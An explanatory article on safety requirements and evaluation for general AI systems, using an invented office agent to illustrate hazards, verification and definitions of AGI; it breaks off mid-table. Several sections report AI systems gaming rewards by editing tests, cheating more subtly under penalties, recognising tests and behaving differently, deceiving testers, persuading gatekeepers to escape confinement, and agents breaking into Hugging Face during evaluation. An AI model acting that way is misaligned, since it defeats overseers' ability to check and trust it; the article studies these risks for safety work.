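# Safety requirements and evaluation for artificial general intelligence

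## General systems and the terms of safety engineering

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the mental work people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines it as a model or system that matches or beats people on all or almost all cognitive tasks; other writers define it differently. Many of the safety questions arise well before a system meets any of these definitions. They apply to any general system, meaning an AI system competent at many kinds of task, including some its makers did not plan for.

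Safety engineering is the discipline of working out how a machine or process could hurt people, and of designing and testing it to make that unlikely. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) traces it to about 1950 and the dangers of space flight and some military equipment. Its early practitioners studied failures such as collapsing structures and overheating chemical processes. In the 1980s the field began to deal with software, which doesn't wear out but can contain mistakes from the start. Self-driving cars and pilotless aircraft then raised another problem, because a car can hit a pedestrian even when all its parts work if its designers misjudged what it should do. Most of the discipline's vocabulary also applies to AI, though some terms apply only loosely.

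### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system does one task, or a few very similar ones. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a clear example. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the machine, it ran on 32 processors and could evaluate 200 million chess positions a second. It lost its first match to Kasparov in 1996 by four games to two. Before the rematch, the IBM team improved its endgame databases and its function for scoring positions, and hired more grandmasters as advisers. Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5 to 2.5.

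Deep Blue's task could be specified completely. The input was a chess position and the time on the clock, the output was a legal move, and the rules of chess determined who won. Its engineers could not list every position it would receive, but they knew in advance that every input would be a chess position and that the worst result of a bad move would be a lost game.

A single present-day general system can summarise a contract, write a web server and explain a blood test, and users keep finding uses for it that its developer did not anticipate. When such systems were still hypothetical, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that the wider the range of settings in which people use a system, the harder it is to write valid tests and requirements for it.

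### How a language model becomes an agent

Most current general systems are built around a language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text. A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units, with a number called a weight setting the strength of each connection between units. The model acquires its abilities through training rather than having them programmed by hand. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network. With text, the task is usually to predict the next word or part of a word. When the prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the error would have been smaller. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

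Pre-training produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but mostly just continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, the developer makes the model more useful by training it further on examples of good answers, then using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Many models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering.

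A model by itself only turns an input into an output. Developers turn it into an agent by adding scaffolding, which is software that connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer's files. The user states a goal. The model produces a command, the scaffolding executes it and returns the result as new input, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or something stops it. Engineers therefore distinguish the model from the system around it. GPT-5 was a model, for instance, while the ChatGPT of the same period was a system that combined several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The distinction matters for safety because a new tool can introduce a danger, or a new filter remove one, without any change to the model's weights.

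The later steps use an invented case, the *example agent*, which writes code, browses the web and handles office work such as email and spreadsheets. Its developer expects 10 million users, each of whom will give it 20 tasks a week. That makes 200 million tasks a week, or roughly 10 billion a year. A mistake that occurs in one task in a million would happen 200 times a week.

### Hazards, risks and requirements

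A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a syringe pump delivering a drug to a patient at the wrong rate. The patient may not have been harmed yet, and a nurse may notice in time. An equivalent hazard for the example agent would be having permission to delete a user's files while working from an instruction it has misread.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Suppose the example agent sends an email to the wrong colleague in one task in 10,000, and destroys a firm's only copy of its accounts in one task in 10 million. At full use, it would send 20,000 stray emails and destroy 20 sets of accounts a week. On the simplest measure, probability multiplied by severity, the lost accounts are the larger risk if losing one set is more than a thousand times as bad as sending one stray email, which seems likely.

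A safety requirement states what a system must or must not do, precisely enough that evidence can show whether the system meets it. "The agent shall not delete a file unless the user has confirmed that deletion" is a safety requirement because a tester can look for deletions without a confirmation, whereas "The agent must be careful with files" is too vague to test.

Engineers traditionally derive many safety requirements by analyzing hazards. Fault tree analysis starts from a known hazard and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. For a syringe pump, the failures at the bottom of the tree might include a sticking valve or a broken resistor. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from the known ways a part can fail and works up to the effect on the whole machine. If either method shows that one sticking valve is enough to cause an overdose, the engineers write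 a requirement for a second valve or some other protection. Both methods depend on tracing causes through a design. Developers can do that for an agent's scaffolding, but only to a small extent for the weights of a large model, whose inner workings remain poorly understood.

### Verification and validation

NASA distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means checking whether a product conforms to its specification, while validation means checking whether it does what its users need in the place where they will use it.

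In one of NASA's examples, a requirement calls for a red flag on a safety pin, with the words "Remove Before Flight" in black letters, and an inspector verifies it by looking at the pin. Another requirement, that the pilot can reach every control, takes more work to verify. A pilot might sit in a cockpit mock-up and go through the tasks of a flight. Suppose pilots also expect to read those controls in poor light, but the specification doesn't include this. The cockpit would pass verification but fail validation the first time a pilot tried it in the dark.

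Real projects fail in this way, and NASA warns of the delays, rework and compromises that follow. Its main remedy is to write an early description of how people will operate the system, and to keep talking to those people during design. It also recommends that actual users take part in validation whenever possible.

The same gap could appear with the example agent's file-deletion requirement. Suppose a test team gives the agent 10,000 tasks that involve deleting files and finds that it asks for confirmation before every deletion, which is good evidence for verification. Office workers then try the agent for a week. It asks for confirmation so often that they click "yes" without reading the request, and it sometimes replaces a file's contents with a blank page, which is not strictly a deletion. The users lose work even though the agent has met its requirement. Repeating the original test would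 not have revealed this, because the mistake was in the wording of the requirement.

Testing is only one of the four verification methods that NASA lists, along with inspection, demonstration and analysis, which includes mathematical models and simulation. Testing takes the most resources and yields data only at separate points under controlled conditions. Engineers have to infer how the system behaves between those points, and the inference is more reliable when the system's behavior changes smoothly as conditions vary.

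### Operational design domains and safeguards

An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions and uses for which engineers design and assess a system. The term is most familiar from self-driving cars, where the conditions include road layout, speed limits and weather. One car's domain might be mapped city streets with speed limits of up to 60 kilometres an hour and no snow. Evidence that the car is safe in those conditions does not show that it is safe outside them, such as on a snowy mountain road.

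McDermid and colleagues use the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory to show how hazards and their remedies depend on the setting. In the care home, the robot moves among frail people who may turn or stumble without warning, so its designers limit the force it can apply. In the factory, the people in danger are mostly maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before anyone comes near.

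Even a single component's safety is hard to assess without knowing how it will be used. One of the three researchers advised on a flat electric motor for cars, which a manufacturer might fit at every wheel, at both front wheels and on the rear axle, or only at the rear. A car-safety standard allows the motor to be analysed "out of context", but this means covering every arrangement, which the researchers found more complex than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose model is also a component, with far more possible uses.

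The developer of the example agent could still specify a domain in an afternoon, for instance coding and office work in the user's own accounts, with no medical dosing and no control of physical machinery. But the developer needs safeguards to keep 10 million people's use of the agent within that domain.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of a failure or the harm it causes. A filter that blocks requests outside the domain lowers the chance. Keeping a backup copy of every file for 30 days reduces the harm if the agent deletes the wrong one, though it doesn't prevent the deletion. Developers usually combine several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. This helps less when the same cause can defeat them together, which engineers call a common cause failure. If the example agent's developer used a copy of the same model to monitor for dangerous commands, a misleading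 web page that led the agent to issue one might also lead the monitor to miss it.

### Two kinds of evaluation

Developers and outside testers of AI systems call many of their tests evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what a system can do when testers help it do its best. Testers might give the example agent good hacking tools, detailed advice and a hundred attempts, and see whether it can break into a mock company network. A behaviour evaluation measures what a system tends to do, and how often, under given conditions. Testers might give the agent 10,000 ordinary office tasks and count how often it opens a private folder when the task gives it no reason to.

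An agent that is able to break into the network may never try to in ordinary use, and one that is unable to may still pry into folders every day. If the agent fails to break in despite all the help, that is some evidence that it lacks the ability, and its inclinations then matter less for that particular harm. A low count of opened folders supports the claim that the agent rarely opens them under conditions like those of the test.

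### Three decisions

Safety work in aviation and medicine has traditionally focused on one decision, whether to put the product into service, and McDermid and colleagues note that later updates receive less scrutiny. The developer of a general system must make more than one such decision.

The earliest decision is whether to train the model and test it. Training is expensive, and testing an agent means giving it tools and letting it act, so the test environment has to be secure. The next is whether to use the model internally, with the developer's own staff and systems relying on it before or without a public release. Bengio and colleagues single out this stage as one where policymakers and the public know especially little about how developers evaluate and safeguard their models. The last is whether to release the model publicly, after which the example agent could carry out 200 million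 tasks a week. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can monitor how people use it, change it or withdraw it, but it cannot recall weights once it has published them, and publication makes it easier for other people to remove the safeguards.

Verification also has to continue after release, because developers keep training and adjusting their models. NASA treats a completed verification as valid only while the design stays the same. After changing a product, engineers can rerun tests it passed before to check whether fixing one fault has caused another, a practice known as regression testing. An update to the example agent calls for at least regression testing.

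For any of these decisions, an assessor has to answer five questions in order. The first is how general the system is, which determines the range of uses and hazards to consider. The second is what requirements the system must satisfy. The third is what level of ability, or what finding, should trigger more tests or stronger safeguards. It is better to settle this before the results come in, when nobody has a result to defend. The fourth is what the tests show, and the fifth is what the developer or a regulator then decides. The assessor usually has to return to an earlier question. For example, if an agent passes all its tests but then causes office workers to lose files, the assessor has to rewrite the requirement.

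## Why broad competence changes the safety problem

The example agent met its file-deletion requirement but still lost people's work by overwriting files, which the requirement's writer hadn't thought of. The developer can add overwriting to the requirement. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter by the philosopher Bostrom and the AI theorist Yudkowsky, argues that a general system will always produce another such case, so an assessor has to check something other than its behaviour. The chapter predates large language models.

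### The argument from unforeseen contexts

The argument has six steps:

1. Engineers make a reactor or a toaster safe by foreseeing what could happen in it, and designing it so that none of those events is a catastrophe.
2. A general system acts in contexts that neither its designers nor its users foresaw.
3. No list of good behaviours can therefore cover everything the system will do.
4. Its designers must instead specify good behaviour by its consequences, in a form such as "X such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans".
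5. A system can satisfy that kind of specification only if it works out the consequences of its own actions.
6. To verify that the system is safe, one must therefore verify what it is trying to do.

Engineers designing a reactor plan for failing valves, failing computers and an overheating core, while those designing a toaster plan for bread. Only the designer knows what the toaster is for, so if someone puts cloth in it, the cloth may catch fire. A list of such cases would not work for a general system, as human beings illustrate. People feed themselves through millions of different activities that have little in common except the result, and they walked on the Moon although none of their ancestors had to cope with a vacuum.

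Deep Blue shows that people can have confidence in a machine without knowing what it will do. Even if its programmers could have stored a good move for every chess position, the machine would have played only as well as they did, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov. So they gave up the ability to predict its moves, but they could still predict, with some justification, that those moves would tend to lead to wins.

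The comparison makes the general case look easier than it is. Winning at chess is exactly defined, unlike "not harmful to humans". The programmers could not be certain that their machine would win, as its loss in the 1996 match showed, but they could improve the odds by having it play more games. That worked because every future input would be another chess position. Someone who watches the example agent complete 10,000 office tasks can't be similarly sure what 10 million users will ask for next.

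Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that their position is awkward for an engineer. They imagine an aircraft designer who doesn't know whether his machine will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but promises that it's very safe. They can't see what other guarantee anyone could give for a system that solves unforeseen problems. To distinguish such a promise from wishful thinking, they want a procedure that never passes an unsafe system. They suggest inspecting the system's design to see whether it searches for solutions that people would call ethical, but they don't explain how to do this.

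They draw three conclusions. Even if the programmers do everything right, nobody may be able to predict the system's particular actions, only that they will be safe. Verification becomes harder because it can no longer establish safe behaviour in every setting and must instead establish what the system is trying to do. Engineers also have to design the system's ethical reasoning.

### Safety engineering instead of machine ethics

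In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox reach much the same view by criticizing machine ethics, the field that asks which moral principles to build into machines. They complain that most of its papers argue about whether to install Kantian, utilitarian or some other ethics, and that the debate has produced no real progress on safety. The familiar model for this approach is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which begin with a ban on harming people. Yampolskiy and Fox think any such rules will fail because no set of rules covers every situation, rules interact in ways that leave loopholes, and a system more intelligent than the people who wrote the rules could get around them.

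Showing that a machine knows right from wrong wouldn't show that it acts on that knowledge. A machine could pass a "Moral Turing Test" just by predicting how people answer moral questions. The example agent could explain why it shouldn't open a colleague's private folder, and then open it. In the terms of the previous section, the test is a capability evaluation that people might mistake for a behaviour evaluation.

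The economist Robin Hanson argued that people needn't care much what robots want if the robots obey the law and respect property. Yampolskiy and Fox allow that this standard may be enough for machines of roughly human ability, but they reject it for much more capable ones, because law works through the fear of punishment and the benefits of cooperation. A machine far more powerful than any state could escape punishment, and it would not need anything people offered in return for good behaviour.

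They want systems whose goals are safe from the start and stay safe while the system redesigns itself over thousands of generations. Ideally, each version would prove that it and its next upgrade are safe, and outsiders could check the proof. They acknowledge serious obstacles, including Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem states that if a formal system strong enough to do arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can already prove P. If it could prove that sentence for every P, including the false statement 0 = 1, it would prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. This causes trouble for an AI system that approves only successors it can prove safe. If the successor reasons by the same rules, approving it seems to require trusting everything it will go on to prove.

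This has little bearing yet on the example agent. A language model's weights aren't a set of axioms, and nobody has a formal statement of such a model's goals that a proof could start from. MIRI adds that even a successful proof would only be strong evidence, since the proof's assumptions about the world might be wrong.

### Why sandbox tests and specifications fall short

A sandbox is an isolated environment where testers can let a system act without affecting anything outside it. MIRI argues that broad use makes sandbox tests hard to write, partly because there are so many possible situations to test. Suppose that tasks for the example agent differ in 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether a file is shared, whether the user is an administrator and whether a web page contains hidden instructions. These features have 2<sup>30</sup> combinations, slightly more than a billion, so 10,000 different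 test tasks cover about one in 100,000 of them. If the features act independently, engineers can test each one without trying every combination, but they can't assume independence in a large neural network. MIRI quotes Hinchman and colleagues, who wrote about autonomous Air Force systems in 2012 that testing every state was becoming impossible. They said that a test team can report at most that the system appears safe after a given amount of testing.

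A general system also poses a hazard that ordinary software doesn't. It is useful because it can model its surroundings, which include the people who test it. If it is pursuing some target, it can choose actions for their effect on what the testers believe. MIRI describes a system that makes itself look safer than it is because passing the inspection serves its goals. "Deception" here means only that the planning process has identified a human misconception as useful, which doesn't require malice or any other humanlike motive.

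Specifications also have gaps. A rule meant to forbid deception, such as "don't communicate information you believe to be false", still permits omissions and statements that are literally true but misleading. A programmer might use machine learning to reward scenes in which a camera records people smiling, and end up with a system that produces smiles by some method that would never occur to a child. MIRI warns that harmless early results would be poor evidence of long-term safety if the system later became more powerful.

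### Do the steps follow?

Engineers rely less on predicting failures than the examples of the reactor and the toaster suggest. A fuse cuts off the current whatever caused the surge, and a reactor has a containment building in case its other protections fail. Both limit the damage a machine can do to its surroundings, even if the designer doesn't know exactly what will go wrong.

The claim that no list can be complete is also too broad. It is true of lists of good actions, but a prohibition can work in situations nobody imagined if the forbidden act has to pass through a point the developer controls. If the example agent can send money only through one payment tool, the scaffolding can require the user's approval there, whatever situation led to the payment. This method fails for a command line, which offers countless ways to destroy a file, and for harms that depend on meaning, such as a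 misleading sentence in a contract summary. Bostrom and Yudkowsky claim only that there "may be" no local specification of good behaviour, which is easier to defend.

A developer who specifies safety by consequences still has to write requirements. "Not harmful to humans" is no more testable than "careful with files". Someone has to decide which harms count, to whom and over what period. Some of the resulting requirements will be local again, such as a rule that the agent must ask before it does anything irreversible.

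#### Training in place of programming

Bostrom and Yudkowsky write as if designers would put a specification into the machine. Developers of language models instead supply examples and rewards, and training keeps whatever adjustments raise the score. Suppose the developer rewards the example agent whenever its code passes a set of software tests. The agent can earn that reward by writing correct code or by editing the tests. Training this way widens the gap between what the developer meant and what the system learned, which strengthens the case for finding out what the system is trying to do.

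Training also makes that harder to find out. Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate the difficulty with a narrow system, a program that a bank uses to judge mortgage applications. The bank withholds the applicants' race from the program, yet the program rejects black applicants who are as qualified as the white applicants it approves. If the program is a decision tree, an auditor may discover that it relies on addresses in poor districts. If it's a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to learn why, or even how, race affects the result. For general systems, Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed inspecting the design, but developers went on to build neural networks.

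Training also teaches a language model a great deal about what people mean, so it may fill gaps in an instruction sensibly. For example, a model told not to delete files may also refrain from blanking them. MIRI considered it hopeless to code a complete set of decision criteria by hand, and developers have not had to. But a model can understand an instruction without acting on it, as the objection to moral tests shows, so the assessor still needs evidence about its behaviour.

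A trained network may not be trying to do any one thing. It may have a large collection of habits that different situations bring out. In practice, an assessor can treat the system's aim as whichever result it keeps reaching when the obstacles change. The developer might let the example agent edit the software tests, then block the editing, then leave a copy of the expected outputs where the agent can find it. If the agent writes working code each time, it is fair to describe its aim as working code. If it edits the tests when it can and copies the outputs when it can't, its aim is better described as a passing score. This evidence comes from behaviour under test, so it is weaker for contexts unlike those tested.

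#### Verified aims or just better evidence

If no test programme can cover every context, passing behaviour tests is not enough to show that a general system is safe. Bostrom and Yudkowsky go further and say that the assessor must verify the system's aims. That conclusion needs another premise, because live monitoring, backups or tighter permissions might make up for the contexts that the tests missed. Good aims wouldn't be sufficient either, since an agent that is trying to tidy a folder exactly as its user asked can still pick the wrong folder.

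Their conclusion is more convincing for a system that can tell when it is being tested. An agent that cheats only when nobody seems to be checking will pass every test if it recognises them all, just as a dependable agent would. Even a million passes would not help tell the two apart. If the cheating agent instead recognises only half the tests and cheats in a fifth of the rest, it passes any single test 90% of the time, but 20 in a row only about 12% of the time. Twenty straight passes would then raise the odds that an agent is dependable by a factor of about eight. Behaviour tests therefore keep much of their value if the system often mistakes them for ordinary use.

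In a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that current systems can recognise some tests and adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). The arithmetic above shows that how often this happens matters a great deal, but his claim does not include a rate.

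#### Limits on access

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes between controlling an AI system's motivations and controlling its options. He uses the term "dangerous inputs" for contexts in which the system could succeed in going rogue. A developer that removed every such context could prevent that kind of harm without verifying the system's motivations.

Yampolskiy and Fox describe what confining a system far more intelligent than its keepers could require. In their example, a scientist has devised two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test, and asks the confined system which to try first. The system can answer with one bit per option, which leaves little room for a hidden message. A wrong answer would delay the scientist by about three years. Because the scientist devised both cures, neither can be a trick by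 the system to escape. Trained experts would review every question before anyone asked it. Even so, Yampolskiy and Fox call confinement a stopgap, because a sufficiently intelligent system might persuade a gatekeeper to release it.

Such strict limits remove most of the system's usefulness. People want the example agent to read their mail, run code and open web pages. If it could only read one folder and show its answer to the folder's owner, the developer could worry much less about its aims. If it could send email from 10 million accounts, it could do serious damage without exceeding its permissions, and the developer would have to rely on evidence about how it behaves. MIRI also points out that a restricted agent may use its problem-solving ability to find loopholes in the restrictions. Access limits can therefore substitute for verified aims when a system is weak or has few permissions,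 but they become less adequate as its abilities or permissions grow.

### The case for not building unscoped systems

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres treat the difficulty of testing AGI as a reason to stop pursuing it. They argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, because the application determines what to test, but cannot do so for a system defined only as able to do more or less anything. They conclude that developers should build well-defined systems for particular purposes and question the goal of AGI. Much of the paper traces that goal to a group of ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. This history might explain why some developers adopted the goal, but the engineering argument doesn't depend on it.

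A hospital or a regulator can fairly answer that general systems already exist and somebody has to judge them. The developer may also be able to specify the missing scope after training, as the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposes to do with operational design domains. But both answers concern existing systems and don't show that anyone should train the next, broader one. Gebru and Torres have a serious point about that decision, because the developer is about to spend a great deal of money on something it doesn't yet know how to assess.

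Yampolskiy and Fox share many of the concerns about superintelligence that Gebru and Torres criticise, but the two pairs take similar positions here. Yampolskiy and Fox call AGI research unethical unless careful safety design comes first. They propose that expert review boards, like those that have overseen university research on human subjects since the 1970s, sort proposals into narrow work and work that might lead to AGI. The boards could put the second kind under supervision, limit its funding or ban it. As a precedent they cite the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA that most of them later followed. Sorting AI proposals this way would be hard today, because "train a network to predict the next word" sounds like a narrow project, and the network becomes broadly competent only once it is large and has been trained on enough text.

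### Bounded services and specialised systems

K. Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that society can have very broad AI competence without building one broad agent. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, each service performs a bounded task with bounded resources and then delivers its result. One translates, another designs a circuit, and others do the research that produces new services. Together they could do anything a general agent could, including improving AI, without any single system pursuing long-range goals of its own. If Drexler is right, an assessor could return to something like ordinary engineering, in which each service has a defined task and separate services check one another's work.

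The main difficulty is combining the services. Whatever chooses which service to call and passes results between them faces the same unforeseen contexts as a general agent. Two services that each pass their tests can also cause harm together, for example if a mail reader forwards a stranger's hidden instruction to a payment service as though it came from the user. The services may not be independent either. A developer could divide the example agent into a coder, a mail sorter and a web reader but run all three on the same model, so a flaw in that model could affect all of them. Division would still help, because software would have more points at which to record each request, refuse it or ask a person than with a single agent doing the whole job.

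In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also favour specialised systems, but on grounds of performance and feasibility. They reason that if a system with finite energy spreads its effort over an unlimited range of tasks, each task gets almost nothing. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method works best on every problem, and "negative transfer", in which learning one task harms performance on another. Their preferred example of success is AlphaFold, which its makers designed specifically to predict protein structures. They also reject humans as an example of generality, since even Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, is poor at chess compared with computers.

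Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to an earlier form of this view. He holds that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, and under real limits can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. That may be true, but it doesn't make the breadth that matters for safety impossible. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible problems, most of which have no useful structure. Contracts, computer code and blood tests have a lot of structure, some of it shared, so the theorem doesn't rule out one system that is good enough at all three for people to rely on it.

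Goldfeder and colleagues' alternative wouldn't necessarily be easier to assess, either. They would combine specialists into systems with deliberately engineered coordination, which would give an assessor defined parts to examine. But they most want systems that adapt quickly. Their "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" could adapt to beat people at any task people can do, and could learn useful tasks that people can't. A system that learns new skills quickly can move beyond the domain in which it was assessed, and the assessor would have to decide which new skills call for a new assessment.

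### Ordinary software, or systems that pursue scores

In a November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, two longtime critics of environmental alarmism extend their scepticism to AI, though they claim no expertise in the field. They doubt that AI systems act on motivations of their own, and think the clearest dangers come from governments, criminals and others who misuse powerful tools. In their experience, new risks and their remedies usually resemble old ones more than people admit.

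Their sharpest criticism is of "misalignment", the usual term for a mismatch between what an AI system does and what people want from it. They call the concept incoherent because critics apply it both to models that follow instructions, such as by helping with a bioweapon on request, and to models that don't, such as by hacking a website to get an answer. It also seems to require a single human will, though people disagree about nearly everything, including whether machines should kill, as military work on autonomous weapons shows. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. The famous incidents, including the one in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face, involved models in tests meant to probe their limits. They compare such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft until something fails.

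The complaint about the word has some force, but safety requirements can avoid the problem. A developer can adopt separate requirements such as "the agent shall not help to make a biological weapon" and "the agent shall not enter a computer without its owner's permission" without a theory of what humanity wants. The point about commercial models is relevant to decisions about release, but it offers less reassurance about training and internal use, when a model may run without the safeguards its developer will later add to the product. In the Hugging Face case, as the Breakthrough Journal writers themselves note, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its standard protections.

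In his Hinton Lectures in November, Christiano argued that the danger comes from the training itself. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He now leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he gave the lectures in a personal capacity. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026), a Polish account of the first lecture, explains that developers reward good results, and the system finds an easier way to get a good mark than doing what they intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. According to the published summary of the lectures, current methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them.

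The summary adds that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Suppose the developer gives the example agent one point for a solution that appears correct and takes one away when a checker catches it cheating. On a hard task, honest work succeeds 30% of the time, earning an average of 0.3 points. A crude cheat that the checker catches nine times in ten earns an average of minus 0.8, while a subtle cheat that it catches one time in ten earns plus 0.8. Training with these rewards would discourage the crude cheat but favour the subtle one over honest work. The penalty reaches only the cheating that the checker detects, whereas a programmer can remove a known fault from ordinary software by changing the line that causes it. The developer would also record less cheating than before, because the checker misses most of the subtle cheats.

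The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. The Breakthrough Journal writers also say that training rewarded undetected cheating, that this reinforced both the cheating and the cover-up, and that agents then used the same tactics in new situations. They compare this to people learning what they can get away with, and expect better training and containment to deal with it. Christiano thinks the tendency could grow into attempts to escape human control altogether. *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (凤凰网, 2026), citing Business Insider, reports a September 2026 statement in which he said it had long been possible in theory for reinforcement learning to push agents to seek power and cover their tracks. He now considers recent incidents public evidence that the danger is more than theoretical.

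His forecast goes well beyond that evidence. He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems with their own goals decide what happens and people can't stop them. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of takeover at about 50%, though he says no quantitative model supports such a number. A system that pursues a high score on one task might do nothing more once it has the score. According to the summary of his own lectures, the Hugging Face agents lacked two features of a takeover attempt: they didn't treat people as obstacles, and they had no ambition to take full control. The evidence for reward hacking gives the example agent's developer good reason to look for altered tests and concealed failures, but it is much weaker evidence about how far the same tendency would go in a more capable system.

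In a later interview summarised by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Those odds are his own judgement, but developers can check his claim about the next few generations. If better graders teach a model to do the work instead of cheating, it should also cheat less on tasks that don't use those graders.

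## Deciding whether a system is general

An assessor planning tests for the example agent needs some idea of how general it is. Published definitions of AGI use different criteria, including speed of learning, economic output and similarity to an educated adult. A system can therefore meet one definition and fall far short of another, even when everybody agrees on what it can do.

### Reward across all environments

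In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that doesn't mention people at all. They imagine placing an agent in every environment that a computer program could generate. In each environment the agent acts, observes what happens and collects rewards, which they scale so that the total can't exceed 1. The agent's "universal intelligence" is the sum of its expected rewards, with simple environments counting for more:

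Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Without these weights, the sum over infinitely many environments could be infinite.

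Nobody can calculate this number for a real system, because no program can find K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language. The weights favour simple puzzles. An environment that contains a particular law firm's contracts takes a long program to describe, so the example agent's success there would add almost nothing to its score. As Goldfeder and colleagues point out, Legg and Hutter themselves wrote that they would have to solve various practical problems before turning the definition into a test.

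### Efficiency at learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills. In much simplified form, his formula averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

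Suppose two agents start with the same knowledge and both learn to complete 90% of the tasks in an unfamiliar accounting program. One needs 10 worked examples and the other needs 10,000. They would score the same on a test of final performance, but Chollet would rate the agent that needed 10 examples much higher.

The full formula also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so in practice Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation use puzzles that require little prior knowledge. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and plan how to win.

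According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It tried the ARC-AGI-3 games on about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished.

### Performance and breadth

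*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal by researchers at Google DeepMind, rates how well a system performs separately from how broad it is. An "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Each level has a narrow and a general version. Deep Blue, for example, was a narrow Virtuoso system.

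The researchers rated the leading chatbots of the time as "Emerging AGI". Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that no public system had reached Competent AGI, the level closest to most earlier ideas of AGI. An assessor applying the scheme still has to choose the tasks and decide how many a system must do well. The example agent might program better than most professionals but be worse than a careful school-leaver at arranging a meeting. Its level would then depend on how many programming tasks and how many office tasks the assessor included.

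### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on something people care about, and it includes autonomy, which a written exam would not test.

The definition is also hard to apply, because "most" could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages paid. Which work counts as valuable also changes over time. Once software does a job cheaply, the market value of that job falls, and the valuable work that remains is increasingly work that software can't do. An assessor could avoid this problem by fixing the list of jobs in advance, but the list would become outdated as the economy changed.

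### A psychometric score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. It bases its test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 points counts as AGI.

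| Ability | Examples of what the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Inferring an unstated rule, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Updating a short list, following a long video | 2 | 4 |
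| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story or a correction later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images | 0 | 4 |
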